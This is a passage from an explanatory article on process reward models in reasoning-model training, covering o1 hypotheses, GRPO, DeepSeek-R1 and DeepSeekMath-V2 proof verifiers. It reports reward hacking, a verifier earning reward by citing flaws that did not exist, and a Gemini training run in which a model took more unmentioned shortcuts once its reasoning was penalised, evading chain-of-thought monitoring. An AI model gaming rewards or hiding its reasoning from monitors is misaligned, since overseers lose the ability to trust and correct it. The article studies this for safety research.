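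Just after o1's release, Lambert gave a fuller hypothesis in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which drew directly on *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A PRM would make credit assignment easier in reinforcement learning by supplying a reward for each step. If it marked the ninth step as the first mistake, the system could generate new continuations from there and learn from the differences in reward between otherwise similar solutions. A second reward would depend on the final answer.

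Lambert also suspected that o1 used a PRM while answering users. Each time the model reached the end of a step, it might write several candidates for the next one and rate them itself, acting as generator and PRM at once. Lambert had several reasons for this guess:

- The early version of o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, which seemed too much for a model that was probably no larger than GPT-4o.
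- OpenAI could vary the test-time compute over a wide range, as if by changing the width or depth of a search.
- The published chains of thought went back to question earlier steps, and language models usually carry on from their mistakes.

Lambert also had doubts. An OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", and charging by the token would be awkward if separate reward models did part of the work. Running a search for hundreds of millions of people would also be much harder than having one model write a single long text.

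By the end of 2024, the simpler explanation had gained support. *o1 a technical primer* summarises, for a wider audience, a talk in which the computer scientist Sasha Rush compared rival accounts of o1. The primer argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, and that reinforcement learning instead made the model better at searching implicitly, by trying out and rejecting ideas within its chain of thought. Lambert later also argued that o1 had not needed explicit search.

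Disclosures by OpenAI's staff fit this view better. Lambert had thought it odd for a model that writes token by token to recover from its errors, and Lightman had been just as surprised. But Lightman and Brown both reported seeing it happen, and neither described any added search. In its 2025 paper on programming, OpenAI wrote that o1 tests and improves its code "over the course of a single sample". For AIME and the IOI, OpenAI generated and ranked complete solutions, so those results aren't evidence of a search over individual steps either.

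Lambert also hypothesized that OpenAI used step rewards in training. This part is harder to test because a PRM used only in training would not be detectable from o1's answers. DeepSeek later trained R1 to reason in a similar way without step rewards, so o1's abilities alone are not evidence that OpenAI used a PRM.

OpenAI's plans for monitoring its models weigh against o1 having been trained with a process reward model (PRM). In the launch post, OpenAI said it hoped to read o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto them. Taken literally, this doesn't rule out a PRM, since a label for mathematical correctness is neither. But a model rewarded for every step learns to write steps that score well, which could make its chain of thought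 a less faithful account of its reasoning. That would undercut the safety benefit OpenAI had seen in process supervision in 2023.

According to *RSI真的来了！*, a report on Pachocki's 2026 essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), OpenAI's bet on monitoring rested on optimising the result of the reasoning without supervising the process. The model would then have no direct incentive to conceal misaligned ideas in its chain of thought. This is the strongest evidence against a PRM having graded o1's reasoning during training, although it is second-hand and describes a principle rather than o1's specific rewards. It would not rule out a learned verifier that judged only finished answers, as the 2021 verifier did.

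## Why did DeepSeek drop process rewards, and what has been tried since?

DeepSeek's first results with process rewards were good. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small models by reinforcement learning and found that rewarding each step of a solution worked better than rewarding the whole solution. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and trained R1's reasoning with rewards based on final answers instead. By November 2025, it was again using a learned verifier as a reward, this time for proofs.

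### Step rewards in DeepSeekMath

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, because a reward means little until it is compared with what the model usually earns. The standard algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network about as large as the generator. Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. Each answer receives a reward r, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

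A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rare, so with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the group gives no signal about which was better. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the generator from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

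With process supervision, a PRM scores every step. GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose one solution has three sound steps, while another has one sound step, then a mistake, then three steps that build on the mistake. If sound steps score 1 and the others 0, the mean and the standard deviation are again 0.5:

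| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, score | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Right solution, advantage | +3 | +2 | +1 | | |
| Wrong solution, score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong solution, advantage | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Outcome supervision would give every token of the right solution +1 and every token of the wrong one −1. Step rewards penalize the mistake most heavily, but they also penalize the correct step before it. Summing the step rewards also creates a loophole, because splitting the right solution into six correct steps would raise the advantage of its first step from 3 to about 4.5.

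Shao and colleagues trained their reward models using Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that Snell and colleagues also followed later. It labels each step automatically by continuing the solution from that step. A step counts as good if the continuations reach the right answer, so the step labels come from checking final answers. Human labels can be wrong too. Shao and colleagues report that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, citing a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page.

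DeepSeekMath compared step rewards with outcome rewards by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Step rewards did better on two benchmarks, and both beat a simpler method that finetuned the model on its own correct answers. The only evidence is training curves for this one small model. Both versions of GRPO also used a learned reward model, so the experiment did not test whether GRPO would have done as well with a direct check of the answer.

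On the main 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It improved majority-voting accuracy but not the chance that at least one of many samples was right. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A reranker has a similar effect, but it works by choosing among answers that have already been written.

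### R1-Zero and the answer check

DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, but the clearest test of its approach is R1-Zero. For that model, DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and did not first train it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two equally weighted rewards for R1-Zero. The accuracy reward in mathematics was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and in programming it came from running the code on test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, whether outcome-based or process-based.

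DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for the result and the format, but the model began to check its own reasoning steps. Its chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

R1-Zero's answer check is the same kind of signal that Cobbe and colleagues used in 2021 to label their verifier's training data. They needed a learned verifier because no answer key is available when a model faces a new problem. A key is available during training, so DeepSeek could use the answer check directly as the reward, without a learned verifier. This reward has the same main flaw as the labels, since a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still earns the full reward.

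An outcome reward gives every token in a long answer the same advantage. Lightman and colleagues described this credit assignment problem in 2023. DeepSeek compensated for the weak signal by training on many answers. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run, and checking them required no human labelling. By comparison, the human-labelled PRM800K dataset covers 75,000 solutions.

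DeepSeek also considered whether its base model had learned this style of reasoning from OpenAI's models, whose answers appear on some web pages in its pretraining data. It applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Outcome rewards could therefore improve reasoning in a model that had not been trained on o1's output, though the score was far below R1-Zero's.

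DeepSeek still used the 2023 paper's test problems to measure progress. Lightman and colleagues had set aside 500 MATH problems for testing, and these had become a standard benchmark called MATH-500. R1-Zero solved 95.9% of them and the finished R1 solved 97.3%, each with one answer per problem.

### DeepSeek's objections to PRMs

DeepSeek gave three reasons why PRMs had not worked well in its training:

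- **Defining a step.** It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had avoided this problem by finetuning their generator to put each step on its own line.
- **Labelling steps.** Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling is hard to scale up.
- **Reward hacking.** A generator trained against a learned PRM will inevitably find ways to exploit it, DeepSeek argued, citing Gao and colleagues on overoptimisation. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

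DeepSeek's discussion of its PRM runs gives no scores, model sizes or labelling details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from process rewards in general and how much came from the particular models DeepSeek trained.

The report's best evidence for the third objection comes from a different kind of reward model. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a model that predicted which answers people would find helpful. As training continued, the reward from this model rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Hacking was a real problem in DeepSeek's training, but a PRM that grades mathematics might be harder to exploit than a model of people's preferences.

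DeepSeek described another difficulty when explaining why it preferred GRPO to PPO. PPO's value model has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is hard when the model may later revise or contradict earlier parts of a long chain of thought. The same problem affects PRMs of the 2023 kind, whose score for a whole solution stays low after one wrong step even if the model corrects the mistake. Rewarding a model with this score could discourage it from trying doubtful ideas and then backtracking, which R1-Zero learned to do.

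DeepSeek had similar trouble with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo. It split answers into parts and used a value model to guide the search among possible continuations. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, and limiting them could leave the search stuck on a poor line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train well. Search could improve answers at test time, but DeepSeek struggled to keep improving the model by training it on the results.

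DeepSeek limited its conclusion about PRMs in the same way. It accepted that they are good at reranking answers and guiding a search, but said that in its large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required. It added that its failures do not imply that such approaches cannot produce effective reasoning models. PRMs may not even help rerank answers from the newest generators, since *Is PRM Necessary?* found that reranking R1's answers with a separate PRM did no better than voting.

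These conclusions are compatible with the good results of 2024. DeepSeekMath's solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens and addressed problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, where steps are fairly easy to separate. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536. Longer training also gives a generator more chances to find a reward model's mistakes.

### Proofs bring learned verifiers back

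DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's training data because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. A proof problem usually states the conclusion in advance, so reaching that conclusion doesn't show that the proof is correct.

At DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws when asked to check them. The team therefore trained a verifier to score proofs and used its scores to reward a proof generator.

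The verifier is a language model that writes a critique of a proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematical experts score a sample. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

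This verifier judges the reasoning, but its training labels cover the whole proof, so it is neither an outcome reward model nor a PRM in the 2023 sense. The nearest precedent is the small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which a large PRM gave one verdict on each solution.

When only the score was rewarded, the verifier could earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that did not exist. Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify the score. Adding its rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so the figures may somewhat overstate it.

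The generator has to write a proof and then assess it as the verifier would. If it follows the required format, its reward is:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the generator's own mark is close to the verifier's and its critique is accurate. For critiques that are otherwise faultless, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
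|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for marking a failed proof as wrong than for marking it as correct, and a much higher one for fixing it. Before this training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find the errors.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs harder examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the faults reported in each critique. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,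 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

The design avoids two of DeepSeek's earlier objections, since nobody has to divide a proof into steps and most of the labelling is automatic. The third still applies, because repeatedly retraining the verifier takes extra resources. Reward hacking remains possible, but the verifier changes as the generator does, which makes any one weakness harder to exploit for long.

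For the hardest problems, the team started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It selected the highest-scoring proofs, had the model revise them in response to the critiques, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. This is best-of-N reranking with revision added, and the same model wrote and judged the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

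Mathematical experts graded the competition proofs, so those results do not depend on the verifier. DeepSeek's model also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but this evidence is weaker because the verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

### Is process supervision safer?

Safety measures often reduce a model's performance, a loss called an "alignment tax". In 2023, Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision offered a safety benefit without this loss. It had performed better in their tests, so they said it had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics.

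Later evidence shows that training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

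Google's penalty can remove the evidence of a shortcut without changing the behaviour, because a model can stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it. A PRM instead grades whether a mathematical step is correct, and a model can't make a false step true by describing it differently. The model might still learn to write incorrect steps that the PRM grades as correct, but Google's experiment did not test that.

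R1's training was closer to Google's case in how it rewarded safety. DeepSeek judged helpfulness only from the final summary that users read, but its safety reward model scored the entire response, including the chain of thought. This rewarded R1 for keeping harmful content out of its written reasoning as well as its answers.
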